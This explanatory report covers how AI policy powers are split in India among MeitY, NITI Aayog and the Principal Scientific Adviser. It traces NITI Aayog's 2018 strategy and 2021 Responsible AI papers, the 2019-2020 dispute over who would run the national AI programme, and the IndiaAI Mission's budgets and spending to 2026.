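# Who sets AI policy in India: MeitY, NITI Aayog and the Principal Scientific Adviser

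## The three bodies and the powers each one holds

Three bodies in India's central government have claimed a role in artificial intelligence (AI) policy. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for information technology. NITI Aayog is the government's policy think tank, and the Prime Minister chairs it. The Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) is the government's chief adviser on science and technology. Between 2018 and 2026, each wrote or oversaw documents on how India should develop and govern AI, and they did not always agree on who should do what.

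"Setting AI policy" can mean writing a national strategy, as a think tank might, or issuing rules that companies must obey, as a ministry might.

### Four powers

Advising is the weakest power. An adviser studies a question and recommends an answer, but the recipient does not have to follow it.

Running a funded programme means holding a government-approved budget and deciding who benefits from it. India's main example is the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme that the Cabinet approved in 2024 and that MeitY runs. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) are the non-binding national framework that MeitY published in November 2025. They report that by the end of August the Mission was offering more than 38,000 GPUs, the processors on which developers train AI models, at subsidised rates. They also report that it had picked four startups to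 build Indian models and would cover up to a quarter of their computing costs, 40% of that as grants and 60% as equity. Applying is voluntary, but the government gains a good deal of influence over what startups build by choosing which ones get subsidised computing, and it needs no new law to do this.

When people ask who regulates AI, most mean who can make binding rules. In India, a ministry or regulator gets that power from an Act of Parliament and can use it only on the subject the Act covers. Codes of practice and voluntary commitments are not binding rules, even if they look official.

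Another power is coordinating ministries. AI is used in bank lending, hospitals, policing and schools, each of which already has its own ministry or regulator. A coordinator tries to get these bodies to act consistently and to settle overlaps between them. The strength of this power varies widely, from only being able to call a meeting to making decisions that the participating ministries must follow.

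### How MeitY got its field

The President assigns subjects to Indian ministries through rules made under Article 77(3) of the Constitution. President Rajendra Prasad issued what is now the Cabinet Secretariat's *The Government of India (Allocation of Business) Rules, 1961* (1961) on 14 January 1961. Its first schedule lists the ministries, departments and offices, and its second lists the subjects that belong to each. The President then puts ministers in charge of departments, on the Prime Minister's advice.

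MeitY's list begins with "Policy matters relating to information technology; Electronics; and Internet", except the licensing of internet service providers. It also includes the promotion of IT services, help to other departments with e-governance, and semiconductor manufacturing. The most important entry for binding rules covers "Cyber Laws" and the administration of the Information Technology Act, 2000, India's main law on digital platforms. The Rules make MeitY the ministry that administers the Act, but its power to bind companies comes from the Act itself, because the Rules only divide work inside the government.

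As of 27 September 2024, the Allocation of Business Rules did not mention AI in the entries for MeitY, NITI Aayog or the Cabinet Secretariat, the office that serves the Cabinet. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Appendix to the Government of India (Allocation of Business) Rules, 1961* lists nine further amendments by July 2026, so the wording may have changed. Under the 2024 text, MeitY's claim to AI depends on treating AI as a kind of information technology. That is a natural reading, but the Rules do not always assign subjects where an outsider would expect. For instance, they give the advancement of higher mathematics to the Department of Atomic Energy.

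The government can amend ministries' lists of responsibilities to name new technologies. In December 2022 the President added "Matters relating to online gaming" to MeitY's list and, in the same amendment, gave e-sports at multi-sport events to the Department of Sports. In September 2024 the Cabinet Secretariat's *Government of India (Allocation of Business) (Three Hundred and Seventy Seventh Amendment)* (2024) divided cyber security among four bodies. The Department of Telecommunications got the security of telecom networks, and the Ministry of Home Affairs got cyber crime. MeitY got cyber security matters under the Information Technology Act and the job of supporting other ministries. The secretariat of the National Security Council, which the Prime Minister chairs, got "overall coordination and strategic direction".

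The 2024 text lists who coordinates cyber security, but it has no equivalent for AI in the entries for the bodies that have claimed it. Knowing this makes much of the later argument over committees and chairs easier to follow.

### NITI Aayog

NITI Aayog has a weaker legal basis than a ministry that administers an Act, because Parliament passed no law to create it. The government created it through the Cabinet Secretariat's *Resolution* (2015), dated 1 January 2015, to replace the Planning Commission. The Commission had also been set up by a Cabinet resolution, in March 1950, and had lasted nearly 65 years. Another resolution could remove NITI Aayog in the same way.

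The resolution calls for separating the "process" of governance from its "strategy", and places NITI Aayog on the strategy side as a "Think Tank of the government". Its thirteen objectives allow it to advise the central and state governments, design long-term policy and programme frameworks, monitor and evaluate programmes, and offer "a platform for resolution of inter-sectoral and inter-departmental issues". In March 2015 the President gave NITI Aayog an entry in the Allocation of Business Rules by copying in these objectives, but the entry added no regulatory power.

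The resolution gives NITI Aayog no power to make regulations, license or penalise anyone, or distribute money to ministries. Its role in evaluating programmes includes "the identification of the needed resources", but not granting them. The Indian Economic Service's *NITI Aayog (National Institution for Transforming India)*, a page on a government site, says the body works without "the ability to influence the annual allocations". The same page reports some apprehension that NITI Aayog might take up the Planning Commission's allocating role, because a new budget head called "Special Assistance" had appeared in 2015-16 with Rs 20,000 crore (200 billion rupees) in it. But that head belonged to the finance ministry's budget.

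NITI Aayog's last objective allows "other activities as may be necessary" to further the national development agenda, which could be read broadly enough to include operational work. It was briefly responsible for an operational agency, the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs the Aadhaar identity system. The agency moved from the Planning Commission to NITI Aayog in March 2015, and by September the President had moved it to MeitY. Although the episode did not involve AI, it suggests that the boundary between think tank and ministry can shift. That boundary came into question again in the later dispute over the national AI programme.

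NITI Aayog does have influence. The Prime Minister chairs it, the chief ministers of all the states sit on its Governing Council, and its chief executive has the rank of a secretary, the top civil servant in a ministry. People in government therefore presumably read its papers, but its influence depends on that attention, which it can lose.

### The Principal Scientific Adviser

The office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) is older than NITI Aayog and has even fewer formal powers. According to its *About Office of PSA*, the government set it up in November 1999 to give "pragmatic and objective advice to the Prime Minister and the cabinet" on science and technology. The first PSA was A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, the missile engineer who later became President of India. K. VijayRaghavan held the post in 2019, and Ajay Kumar Sood held it when MeitY published the 2025 guidelines.

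The Principal Scientific Adviser's office has no separate entry in the Allocation of Business Rules. In August 2018 the government placed it under the Cabinet Secretariat, whose own entry covers only secretarial help for the Cabinet and its committees, and the rules of business, neither of which concerns science. But the move put the PSA close to the Prime Minister, because the Rules always allot the Cabinet Secretariat's business to the Prime Minister. The PSA can therefore give advice without going through the science ministry or MeitY.

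That same month the government created the Prime Minister's Science, Technology and Innovation Advisory Council (PM-STIAC) and dissolved two older committees that had separately advised the Cabinet and the Prime Minister. Harsh Vardhan, then science minister, told Parliament that the PSA chairs the council by virtue of his post and that the PSA's office is its secretariat. Besides advising, the council is meant to "formulate and coordinate major inter-ministerial missions", according to Vardhan's answer, and the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser says it also oversees how departments carry out its proposals.

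The Cabinet also set up an Empowered Technology Group to coordinate and oversee national policy on buying and developing technologies that need very large outlays. AI seems to qualify because computing is expensive, although the office does not mention AI in its description of the group.

The PSA's influence is hard to judge from mandates alone. *Strengthening Science-Policy Interface*, an article by the PSA's office, lists an "Artificial Intelligence Mission" among the national initiatives the office has developed. The same passage describes the office as informing decisions, a more modest claim that is probably more accurate. Helping to conceive a mission does not bring control of its budget, and MeitY runs the IndiaAI Mission.

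### Who holds what on paper

| Power | MeitY | NITI Aayog | PSA and the PSA's office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Supports other departments on IT matters | Main function, for the centre and the states | Main function, for the Prime Minister and the cabinet |
| Running a funded programme | Runs the IndiaAI Mission | Designs and monitors programmes, without allocating funds | Helps to formulate missions that departments then carry out |
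| Making binding rules | Yes, under the Information Technology Act | No | No |
| Coordinating ministries | No general coordinating entry for AI in the 2024 text | Offers a platform for settling disputes between departments | Coordinates science missions that involve several ministries |

NITI Aayog's recommendations become binding only when a body with legal power adopts them. If, for example, NITI Aayog published a paper recommending that online platforms remove unlawful AI-generated videos, a platform could ignore the recommendation without breaking the law, even if newspapers had reported it as India's new policy. NITI Aayog could not inspect or fine the platform.

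MeitY can make binding rules for online platforms under the Information Technology Act. On 10 February 2026, it notified amendments that extended platforms' due diligence and takedown duties to AI-generated content, as Bar and Bench reported in *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content* (2026). Platforms were legally bound by these duties from 20 February, whether or not a think tank had recommended them. If a recommendation concerned banks, the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, would have to act on it instead of MeitY. If it required a change to an Act, only Parliament could make that change.

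Advice can still have wide influence. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* opens with seven principles from a Reserve Bank committee on AI in finance, which it adapted for every sector within about three months. The guidelines are also non-binding, so the principles reached a wider audience but did not gain legal force.

### The labels in the 2025 guidelines

In the guidelines, the drafting committee called MeitY the "nodal ministry", meaning the one that leads for the government on a subject and answers for it, and made it "responsible for overall adoption and regulation of AI systems". The committee listed NITI Aayog and the PSA's office under "Advisory bodies", which are meant to provide briefings and strategic advice. The same heading includes the AI Safety Institute, which belongs to MeitY's IndiaAI Mission, and an expert committee that MeitY was to set up.

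MeitY's regulatory role is narrower than the word "regulation" suggests. The committee noted that India has no nodal regulator for emerging technologies, and it left each sector's ministries and regulators to issue and enforce that sector's rules. In the committee's fuller description, MeitY promotes adoption "while providing regulatory guidance". As the nodal ministry, it leads on AI but does not command the central bank or the health ministry.

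The label also has a weaker basis than the same words have elsewhere. A note in the Allocation of Business Rules, backed by a presidential order, makes the Ministry of Home Affairs "the nodal Ministry for policy and for coordination" on human rights. MeitY's title for AI comes from a framework that MeitY published and a committee it appointed wrote. Of the eleven people listed on the committee, five worked for the ministry or the IndiaAI Mission and two held fellowships at NITI Aayog. Three members had earlier served on a sub-committee of the PSA's advisory group on AI, and Sood wrote the preface. The title reflects an understanding within the government, a fairly plausible one given MeitY's statutory role, but does not allocate AI to the ministry.

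The PSA fits the scheme least well because it would have had two roles. The committee proposed a new AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries, suggested the PSA as its chair, and listed the PSA's office among its advisers. MeitY would have been one of several government agencies in the group. That arrangement would have separated coordination from the ministry with the budget and the rule-making power, but MeitY set up the group in April 2026 with the IT minister as chair.

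## NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy and 2021 Responsible AI papers

NITI Aayog's formal role in AI policy began with India's 2018-19 budget speech, in which the finance minister, Arun Jaitley, said that NITI Aayog would "initiate a national program to direct our efforts" in AI, including research and the development of applications. In the same speech, Jaitley gave the Department of Science and Technology a Mission on Cyber Physical Systems, which combine computing with physical machinery. The mission would invest in AI and other fields, partly by supporting new centres of excellence.

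On 8 February 2018 the Committee of Secretaries, which brings together the government's top civil servants, asked NITI Aayog to write a "National Strategy Plan for AI" in consultation with ministries, universities and companies, according to a commerce ministry text carried by SCC Online, a legal news site. This was a narrower job than the programme Jaitley had asked for. NITI Aayog could write a plan with the powers it already had, whereas a programme needs a budget and someone to run it.

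NITI Aayog posted its AI strategy on its website on 4 June 2018. By July, MeitY had set up four AI committees of its own. They covered data and platforms, national missions in key sectors, skills and research, and legal, ethical and security issues, so their work overlapped considerably with NITI Aayog's from the start.

### The 2018 discussion paper

Despite its title, NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* was meant as groundwork for a strategy. In the introduction, Amitabh Kant, then the chief executive, called it an "essential pre-read" and wrote that NITI Aayog had "consciously avoided" specifics such as execution and financial implications because those needed wider consultation.

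The paper's slogan was #AIforAll, which NITI Aayog explained as inclusive technology leadership. NITI Aayog wanted AI to raise economic growth and improve life for people whom markets serve badly. It also wanted India to become an "AI garage", where companies would develop products for other developing countries. For example, a tuberculosis test refined in India could later be used in South East Asia or Africa. NITI Aayog accepted that India was behind in research, and proposed that it adapt existing technology while building up its own capacity. The economic case relied on an estimate by Accenture, a consultancy, that AI could add 1.3 percentage points to India's annual growth rate by 2035. Accenture also helped to produce the paper, so the figure deserves some caution.

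NITI Aayog chose five sectors to focus on: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and smart mobility and transportation. Banks and manufacturers were already buying AI because it was profitable, but NITI Aayog argued that in farming or health, much of the benefit goes to people other than the investor, so companies will invest too little unless the government takes the lead. Cancer care is one example of the need. More than a fifth of new patients at Tata Memorial Hospital in Mumbai in 2015 came from four northern and eastern states, and they had travelled over 1,800 km on average.

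The executive summary lists five barriers to adoption:

- too few people with expertise in AI research and its application
- poor access to usable data
- high costs and low awareness
- weak privacy and security rules, including no formal rules on making data anonymous
- too little collaboration

A later chapter has a slightly different list of six, which adds an "unattractive" intellectual property regime.

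The project report for the cyber-physical mission had suggested four tiers of research centres, running from basic research to commercialisation, and NITI Aayog merged them into two. Centres of Research Excellence (COREs) would do basic research, starting at places such as the Indian Institute of Science and the leading Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs). International Centres for Transformational AI (ICTAIs), led by companies, would turn research into products for the five sectors. ICTAI Inc., a separate body with mostly private-sector managers, would choose and fund the ICTAIs. A shared computing platform called AIRAWAT would serve both kinds of centre.

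Despite Kant's disclaimer, the paper includes some cost estimates. NITI Aayog suggested Rs 50 crore to Rs 100 crore (0.5 to 1 billion rupees) for each CORE. An ICTAI would need Rs 200 crore to Rs 500 crore over its first five years, which the government and companies would share. The paper includes no total and names no ministry to pay it. Its closing table of actions assigns almost everything to "the government" without specifying a department. The exception is a task force on intellectual property, which would go to the Ministry of Corporate Affairs and the department for industrial policy.

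The proposed National AI Marketplace was meant to ease the shortage of data. It would have had separate sections for raw data, annotation (labelling data so that a model can learn from it) and finished models. A hospital could have posted a diagnostic problem there, and startups could have offered models to solve it. NITI Aayog wrote that the government was not equipped to build such marketplaces and should write rules enabling private operators to do so, but suggested a few lines later that the government might build the first one.

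### Ethics and privacy in the 2018 paper

NITI Aayog treated ethics mainly as a matter of fairness and transparency. Because training data can contain old prejudices, NITI Aayog suggested finding and reducing bias in each use of AI until better techniques arrived. It also wanted developers to be able to explain a system's decisions, and thought publishing code would help few people.

On privacy, the 2018 strategy recommended a data protection law, backed by sector-specific rules, international standards and self-regulation. It endorsed seven principles from Justice Srikrishna's committee, which was then working on such a law. It also called for research into differential privacy, a mathematical way to learn about a population while revealing almost nothing about any one person.

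The liability proposals were more favourable to developers. NITI Aayog preferred a negligence test to strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm however careful it was. Developers who had taken appropriate steps to design, test and monitor a product would get a "safe harbour" that limited their liability. Nobody could sue over a harm that was only feared. Under these rules, a patient misdiagnosed by an AI tool would probably have to show that someone had been careless, which is hard to do when even the developer cannot fully explain the tool.

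The closest the paper came to proposing an AI regulator was a consortium of ethics councils at the research centres, which would set standard practice for those centres.

### The Centre for Internet and Society's critique

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), an Indian digital rights research organisation, responded within nine days. In *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018) called the strategy a welcome step and discussed its gaps at length. The strategy's text supports some of their objections better than others.

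Their objection to surveillance is the best supported. In the chapter on smart cities, NITI Aayog recommended command centres with "sophisticated surveillance systems that could keep checks on people's movement". It also suggested monitoring social media to predict threats to public peace. It reported that crime in Surat fell by 27% after AI-powered safety systems were introduced, but did not consider other explanations for the fall. The passage does not mention warrants or any other legal limit, and the privacy chapter is mostly about companies' use of data, not the state's.

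Abraham and colleagues called the absence of manufacturing and services an oversight. That criticism is less fair, because NITI Aayog discussed manufacturing and banking and explained why it was leaving them to the market. Abraham and colleagues also objected to the absence of defence. NITI Aayog's reasoning does not justify excluding defence, because private companies will not organise a country's defence on their own.

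On privacy, the critics wrote that the paper did not discuss data minimisation (collecting only the data a task needs) or engage with a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The paper does mention both, but only briefly. It lists data minimisation among the Srikrishna principles and covers the right to explanation in one sentence about French law. The critics also warned against relying too much on self-regulation, although NITI Aayog had put a privacy law and sectoral rules ahead of it.

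Abraham and colleagues also wanted NITI Aayog to spell out what each department could do through regulation, education or research funding. They criticised it for releasing the paper quietly, with no call for public comments.

### From the 2020 drafts to the 2021 principles

NITI Aayog consulted much more widely on its next papers. Its partner, the World Economic Forum, held a workshop through the Forum's Indian technology centre in December 2019. According to Justicia's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll in India* (2020), NITI Aayog presented the resulting working document to ethics experts from around the world on 21 July 2020 and then released it for public comment. The World Economic Forum (2020) described a plan to agree on broad principles while exploring how to enforce them. CIS welcomed the draft's attempt to build on constitutional duties and asked for clear next steps.

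The final version, NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India Part 1* (2021), came out in February 2021 with seven principles:

1. **Safety and reliability:** systems should work as intended, with safeguards, monitoring and compensation for unexpected harm.
2. **Equality:** systems must treat people in the same relevant circumstances equally.
3. **Inclusivity and non-discrimination:** systems should not deny a qualified person an opportunity because of identity, or unfairly exclude people from services.
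4. **Privacy and security:** developers should protect training data and limit access to it.
5. **Transparency:** developers should record how a system works and open it to outside audit as far as possible.
6. **Accountability:** everyone who designs, builds or deploys a system is responsible for their actions, and should assess its risks.
7. **Protection and reinforcement of positive human values:** AI should promote such values and not disturb social harmony.

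NITI Aayog wrote that these principles may be derived from the Constitution and the laws made under it. Several have an obvious source in the Constitution itself. Article 14 guarantees equality before the law, Articles 15 and 16 prohibit discrimination, and the Supreme Court has found a right to privacy in Article 21, which protects life and liberty. For accountability, NITI Aayog cited the state's duty to answer for its actions.

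The seventh principle, with its rule against disturbing social harmony, fits less well with "constitutional morality", the idea on which NITI Aayog based the whole list. The Delhi High Court used this idea in *Naz Foundation* (2009) and the Supreme Court in *Navtej Johar* (2018), both cases on gay sex. By NITI Aayog's own account, constitutional morality protects minorities when the majority's morality conflicts with their basic rights. The harmony rule could be used against minorities, since people often accuse them of disturbing harmony when they claim their rights.

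Fundamental rights mostly bind the state, so a person rejected by a private lender's model would usually need to rely on an ordinary law, even if the principle at stake comes from the Constitution. NITI Aayog acknowledged that India had no overarching AI law and that the 2019 data protection bill had not passed. The paper covered only "narrow AI", which is built for specific tasks, and excluded general AI and superintelligence.

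### Risk-based rules and a proposed council

Part 2 of NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India*, published in August 2021, covers how to put the principles into practice. Its main recommendation is that regulation should become stricter as the potential for harm rises. Where a system could violate fundamental rights or is highly likely to cause harm, the government should consider closer scrutiny and make responsible practices mandatory. Low-risk uses could rely on self-regulation. Where the risk is still unknown, regulators could try a system in a sandbox, a controlled setting in which they watch its effects before wider release.

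Under this approach, the maker of a chatbot that recommends films would mostly regulate itself. A system that decides who receives a welfare payment would face much more demanding checks, even if it used similar technology, because it could wrongly cut off someone's income.

NITI Aayog wanted existing regulators to apply these rules in their own sectors. The Securities and Exchange Board of India, for example, had already required brokers and mutual funds to report their use of AI. To help keep regulators consistent, NITI Aayog proposed an independent Council for Ethics and Technology, whose members would include computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists, civil society groups, companies and a national security expert. The council would update the principles, help ministries draft laws and coordinate policy across regulators, for all digital technology and not just AI. It would work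 with MeitY, among other bodies.

The council would have had no power to give orders. NITI Aayog still said that the council should not become "another layer of unnecessary supervision", which suggests that it expected resistance.

NITI Aayog's earlier draft, the *Working Document*, which was open for comment until 15 January 2021, was stronger in places. It called the council an "oversight body", though it gave the council an advisory role, as the final text did. The larger difference was in public procurement of AI, where the draft proposed ethics committees that would be accountable for enforcing the principles. Each committee would assess the potential harm, recommend whether to approve the system, document its reviews and ensure that whistleblowers were protected. In the final text, NITI Aayog suggested only that complex projects might have something like an expert advisory committee,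 and warned against a process that existed just to issue clearances. This removed the draft's most concrete enforcement mechanism, though the change is defensible because Indian procurement is already slow.

NITI Aayog then applied the principles to facial recognition in a November 2022 discussion paper, which CeRAI, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, describes as Part 3 of the series. The paper's main case was DigiYatra, a service that lets air passengers pass through airports by showing their faces.

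### How far the advice travelled

The clearest early sign of the 2018 strategy's influence was in the science department. In the Ministry of Planning's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a written answer to the lower house of Parliament, planning minister Rao Inderjit Singh said the AI part of the department's cyber-physical mission would follow the strategy's recommendations. He also said the government was still finalising how to implement the strategy, which had been released 18 months earlier.

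The seven principles in MeitY's 2025 guidelines come from the Reserve Bank committee's August 2025 report, not from NITI Aayog's 2021 principles. The two lists partly overlap.

| NITI Aayog, 2021 | Reserve Bank committee, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Safety, resilience and sustainability |
| Equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination | Fairness and equity |
| Transparency | Understandable by design |
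| Accountability | Accountability |
| Positive human values | People first (a loose match) |
| Privacy and security | No separate principle |
| No separate principle | Trust is the foundation |
| No separate principle | Innovation over restraint |

The matches are weak evidence that the Reserve Bank committee borrowed from NITI Aayog, because almost every list of AI principles includes safety, fairness, transparency and accountability, and NITI Aayog wanted its list to be compatible with international standards. The differences are more informative. NITI Aayog had written about balancing innovation against risk, but it never made a preference for innovation a principle. It had also listed privacy separately.

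The papers' influence is easier to trace through people. According to CeRAI, Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, contributed to both 2021 papers. He later chaired the committee that drafted the 2025 guidelines, and the two NITI Aayog fellows served on it. In 2021 NITI Aayog also thanked MeitY, the PSA's office and the Reserve Bank for their input, so the bodies behind the later documents knew the earlier ones.

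The guidelines also leave each sector's regulators in charge of their own field, as Part 2 had recommended. NITI Aayog may have influenced this choice, but those regulators already had the legal powers, and any other arrangement would have meant taking some away.

When the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, reviewed the two 2021 papers, it addressed its suggestions to MeitY "as it steps up as the nodal agency", rather than to NITI Aayog. NITI Aayog has continued to publish, and in October 2025 its Frontier Tech Hub released a roadmap on AI for informal workers that proposed a national mission called Digital ShramSetu. A ministry would have to fund and run the mission, as with the research centres proposed in the 2018 strategy.

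## The dispute over who would run the national AI programme

NITI Aayog came close to running a large AI programme. By September 2019 it had a plan, the finance ministry had cleared Rs 7,000 crore (70 billion rupees) for it, and a draft note was on its way to the Cabinet. MeitY also wanted to run the programme, and about a year later officials told the press that MeitY would.

### Overlapping mandates, 2017 to 2018

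The commerce ministry acted first, appointing a task force on AI in August 2017 under V. Kamakoti, a professor at IIT Madras. Its 18 members were mostly experts and industry leaders, but NITI Aayog, MeitY and the science department also took part, according to GKToday's *V Kamakoti task force constituted by Union Government on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The task force's report, submitted on 19 January 2018, recommended an inter-ministerial National Artificial Intelligence Mission to be the "nodal agency for coordinating AI related activities", according to the official text carried by SCC Online. Analytics India Magazine reported that the task force wanted Rs 1,200 crore for the mission over five years.

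In his budget speech about two weeks later, Jaitley gave NITI Aayog the job of initiating a national AI programme. OpenGov Asia mentioned MeitY's four committees a month after the task force submitted its report, so they were also under way before NITI Aayog published anything.

In July 2018 a junior commerce minister, C. R. Chaudhary, described all three efforts in a written reply to Parliament, which TaxTMI reproduced. The reply was titled "Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission", but Chaudhary did not say who would lead the mission.

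### The two proposals

NITI Aayog's plan would have funded the main institutions in the 2018 strategy. It was public by May 2019, when FII News' *Planned* relayed an Economic Times report on it. MeitY's proposal was much smaller and, according to Analytics India Magazine, was part of the ministry's existing Digital India programme.

| | NITI Aayog | MeitY |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About Rs 7,000 crore | Rs 400 crore |
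| Research | Five Centres of Research Excellence | A national AI centre, announced in January 2019 |
| Applications | 20 centres to turn research into products | Applications and trials in health and education |
| Shared resources | AIRAWAT, a cloud computing platform | A national AI portal |
| Progress by autumn 2019 | Cleared by the Expenditure Finance Committee | Sent to the Expenditure Finance Committee |

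Press reports give two figures for the budget of NITI Aayog's AI proposal. Roychoudhury and Alawadhi wrote in *Finance ministry clears NITI Aayog's artificial intelligence proposal* that NITI Aayog had been asking for Rs 7,500 crore over three years. An official quoted by Analytics India Magazine said the Expenditure Finance Committee (EFC), the finance ministry body that appraises large spending proposals, had cleared Rs 7,000 crore up to 2024-25. The first figure is probably the request and the second the amount cleared. If spending had begun in 2020-21, the yearly average would have fallen from Rs 2,500 crore to Rs 1,400 crore, mostly because the money would have been spread over five years instead of three.

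Inc42's *Govt Appoints New Committee To Resolve NITI, MeitY's Conflict Over AI Mission* gives the two budgets as "INR 7 Cr" and "INR 4 Cr". This is a mistake, because Rs 7 crore would not have paid for even one of the research centres.

### MeitY's objection and NITI Aayog's reply

MeitY officials objected to NITI Aayog's plan at an inter-ministerial meeting in August 2019. According to Electronics B2B, they complained that it overlapped in many places with the ministry's own work. Entrackr reported that MeitY thought it should run the mission itself and had asked the finance ministry to intervene. A NITI Aayog official replied that AI "cannot be a monopoly of one ministry" and should be a national movement, with every department adopting it.

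The overlap between the proposals was fairly small. Both covered health and education and included some sort of national research centre. But MeitY had proposed nothing like AIRAWAT, and its proposed budget was about 6% of NITI Aayog's. The government could probably have removed the duplication by trimming MeitY's proposal, but it would still have had to choose who ran the programme. Roychoudhury and Alawadhi wrote that the "long-standing tiff" was over this choice, and that the dispute had already delayed the national AI centre.

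NITI Aayog's reply did not address who would hold the programme's budget and answer for it, which somebody has to do even if every department can use AI. The official who described the EFC's clearance expected NITI Aayog to be the "line ministry", the department that does both. NITI Aayog therefore stood to receive most of the money while it was warning against a monopoly.

Both sides had a reasonable claim. MeitY was responsible for information technology policy and had experience of running programmes, whereas NITI Aayog's founding resolution describes a think tank. But the finance minister, Arun Jaitley, had named only NITI Aayog in the budget speech. He said it would "initiate" the programme, which could mean designing it for someone else to run.

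Most of this account relies on unnamed officials. Several of the reports also repeat the Economic Times, so their agreement adds little evidence. Roychoudhury and Alawadhi's reporting in Business Standard is the best independent evidence of a dispute. Hunt (2019), in *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles*, relayed a senior NITI Aayog official's denial of any tension: "We work together to take India forward". The denial is hard to believe because the government had just formed a committee to settle the matter.

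### The Principal Scientific Adviser's committee

K. VijayRaghavan, then the Principal Scientific Adviser, chaired the four-member committee, which the press had reported on by 23 October 2019. The other members were NITI Aayog's chief executive and the top civil servants at MeitY and the Department of Science and Technology. An unnamed official said the committee's task was to remove duplication and specify which agency would do what.

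The other three members each led a body with its own AI plans, including the science department, which was running the cyber-physical systems mission. VijayRaghavan's office was the only one not competing for the programme, but as Principal Scientific Adviser he had no authority to award it. Even if the committee worked out a settlement, the Cabinet would still have to approve the mission and its budget.

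The EFC's clearance had evidently not settled who would run the programme. In September, Roychoudhury and Alawadhi expected VijayRaghavan to lead a task force that would pick projects for AI. By late October, the reported job was to divide the work between agencies. The Ministry of Planning did not mention the committee or MeitY when it answered Parliament's questions about NITI Aayog's strategy that December.

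### NITI Aayog's design for AIRAWAT

NITI Aayog kept working on its plan in the meantime. In January 2020 it published *AIRAWAT*, a detailed design for the computing platform. India then had only two of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, down from five 18 months earlier. Both were for research, and NITI Aayog argued that India's existing supercomputers had no spare capacity and were unsuited to AI.

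NITI Aayog's paper proposed one central facility with more than 100 petaflops of capacity, which researchers, startups and government bodies across India could use over a network. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. NITI Aayog wrote that this would exceed the capacity of India's top 20 supercomputers combined, but the comparison favours the proposed facility, because AI calculations need less numerical precision than weather models do and the same machine can do many more of them per second. The paper's appendix lists Japan's ABCI supercomputer at 37 petaflops at the usual precision for scientific computing and 550 for AI.

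NITI Aayog decided against renting commercial cloud capacity for a national platform because it worried about sharing data and unpredictable bandwidth costs. It wanted the government to pay for AIRAWAT, perhaps by adding to the budget of the National Supercomputing Mission. A university or similar institution would host the machine, and a contractor chosen by open tender would build and maintain it. The platform could be ready six months after the money was approved. The paper has no cost estimate because NITI Aayog preferred to let bidders set the price.

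An inter-ministerial task force would have overseen all this and approved large projects and the prices for users outside research. NITI Aayog recommended setting up the task force immediately and did not propose to run the platform itself. It may have expected by then to lose the programme, although its 2019 plan had also included a high-level task force.

### The settlement

MeitY would run the mission, according to high-ranking government sources in an Economic Times report that Communications Today republished as *MeitY to implement AI mission, while Niti Aayog will help in planning*. A senior official said NITI Aayog would help with planning and support. MeitY was drafting a new proposal with a budget "close" to NITI Aayog's. It would also absorb the centres of excellence that the government already ran in AI, financial technology and other fields.

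The republished report is undated but probably dates from October 2020 or soon after. It says the committee was formed "last year" and quotes the IT minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, speaking "recently" at a government AI summit. This was almost certainly RAISE 2020, which MeitY and NITI Aayog held together from 5 to 9 October 2020, according to PIB's *RAISE- 2020 Summit* (2020). The government does not appear to have published the committee's findings or an order recording the decision, so the account of the settlement's terms also relies on unnamed officials.

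In the same report, a NITI Aayog official said "Niti does not get into implementation of programmes or projects", with a few exceptions such as the Atal Innovation Mission, which supports school laboratories and startups. This accurately describes NITI Aayog's usual work, but not its role in 2019, when it was circulating a Cabinet note for a Rs 7,000 crore programme that it expected to lead. The official who made the "monopoly" remark may have been a different person, but NITI Aayog's position had still changed a great deal, and the later statement reads like a polite admission of defeat.

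### The IndiaAI Mission

The official quoted in 2020 had expected a Cabinet note soon, but the Cabinet did not approve the IndiaAI Mission until 7 March 2024. Its budget was Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years, nearly one and a half times that of NITI Aayog's plan, before adjusting for inflation. PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* names IndiaAI, a division of the Digital India Corporation, a company under MeitY, as the body in charge. This notice, which does not mention NITI Aayog, is the firmest evidence that MeitY won, because it is an official record of who would run the programme.

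The Mission has seven parts: computing, Indian-built models, datasets, applications for public problems, training, startup finance, and safe and trusted AI. Some of this, including the shared computing and an AI marketplace, resembles NITI Aayog's plans. But MeitY organised the computing differently, by subsidising time on private providers' GPUs, which is close to the option NITI Aayog had rejected for AIRAWAT.

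AIRAWAT was built in some form. The June 2023 TOP500 list ranked a machine of that name 75th in the world, located at the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in Pune, a research organisation under MeitY.

The research centres in NITI Aayog's plan are harder to trace, because neither the five Centres of Research Excellence nor the 20 application centres are among the Mission's seven parts. By July 2026 the government had approved 58 AI Centres of Excellence, as ANI reported in *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026), but the report does not connect them with the plan.

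India has since described MeitY's role more broadly than the 2020 settlement did. *India AI* (2025), an entry that India's contact point submitted to an OECD database, lists MeitY as responsible for both developing and implementing the national strategy. The entry is weak evidence, though, because its answer on monitoring is about Chile's AI strategy.

### Spending by 2026

MeitY has spent the Mission's money slowly. The figures below are from *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a report on the ministry's budget by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology.

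| Rs crore | 2024-25 | 2025-26 | 2026-27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeitY's request | 551.75 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Original budget | 551.75 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Revised budget | 173 | 800 | Not yet set |
| Spent | 19.24 | 256.86 (to December) | Not yet known |

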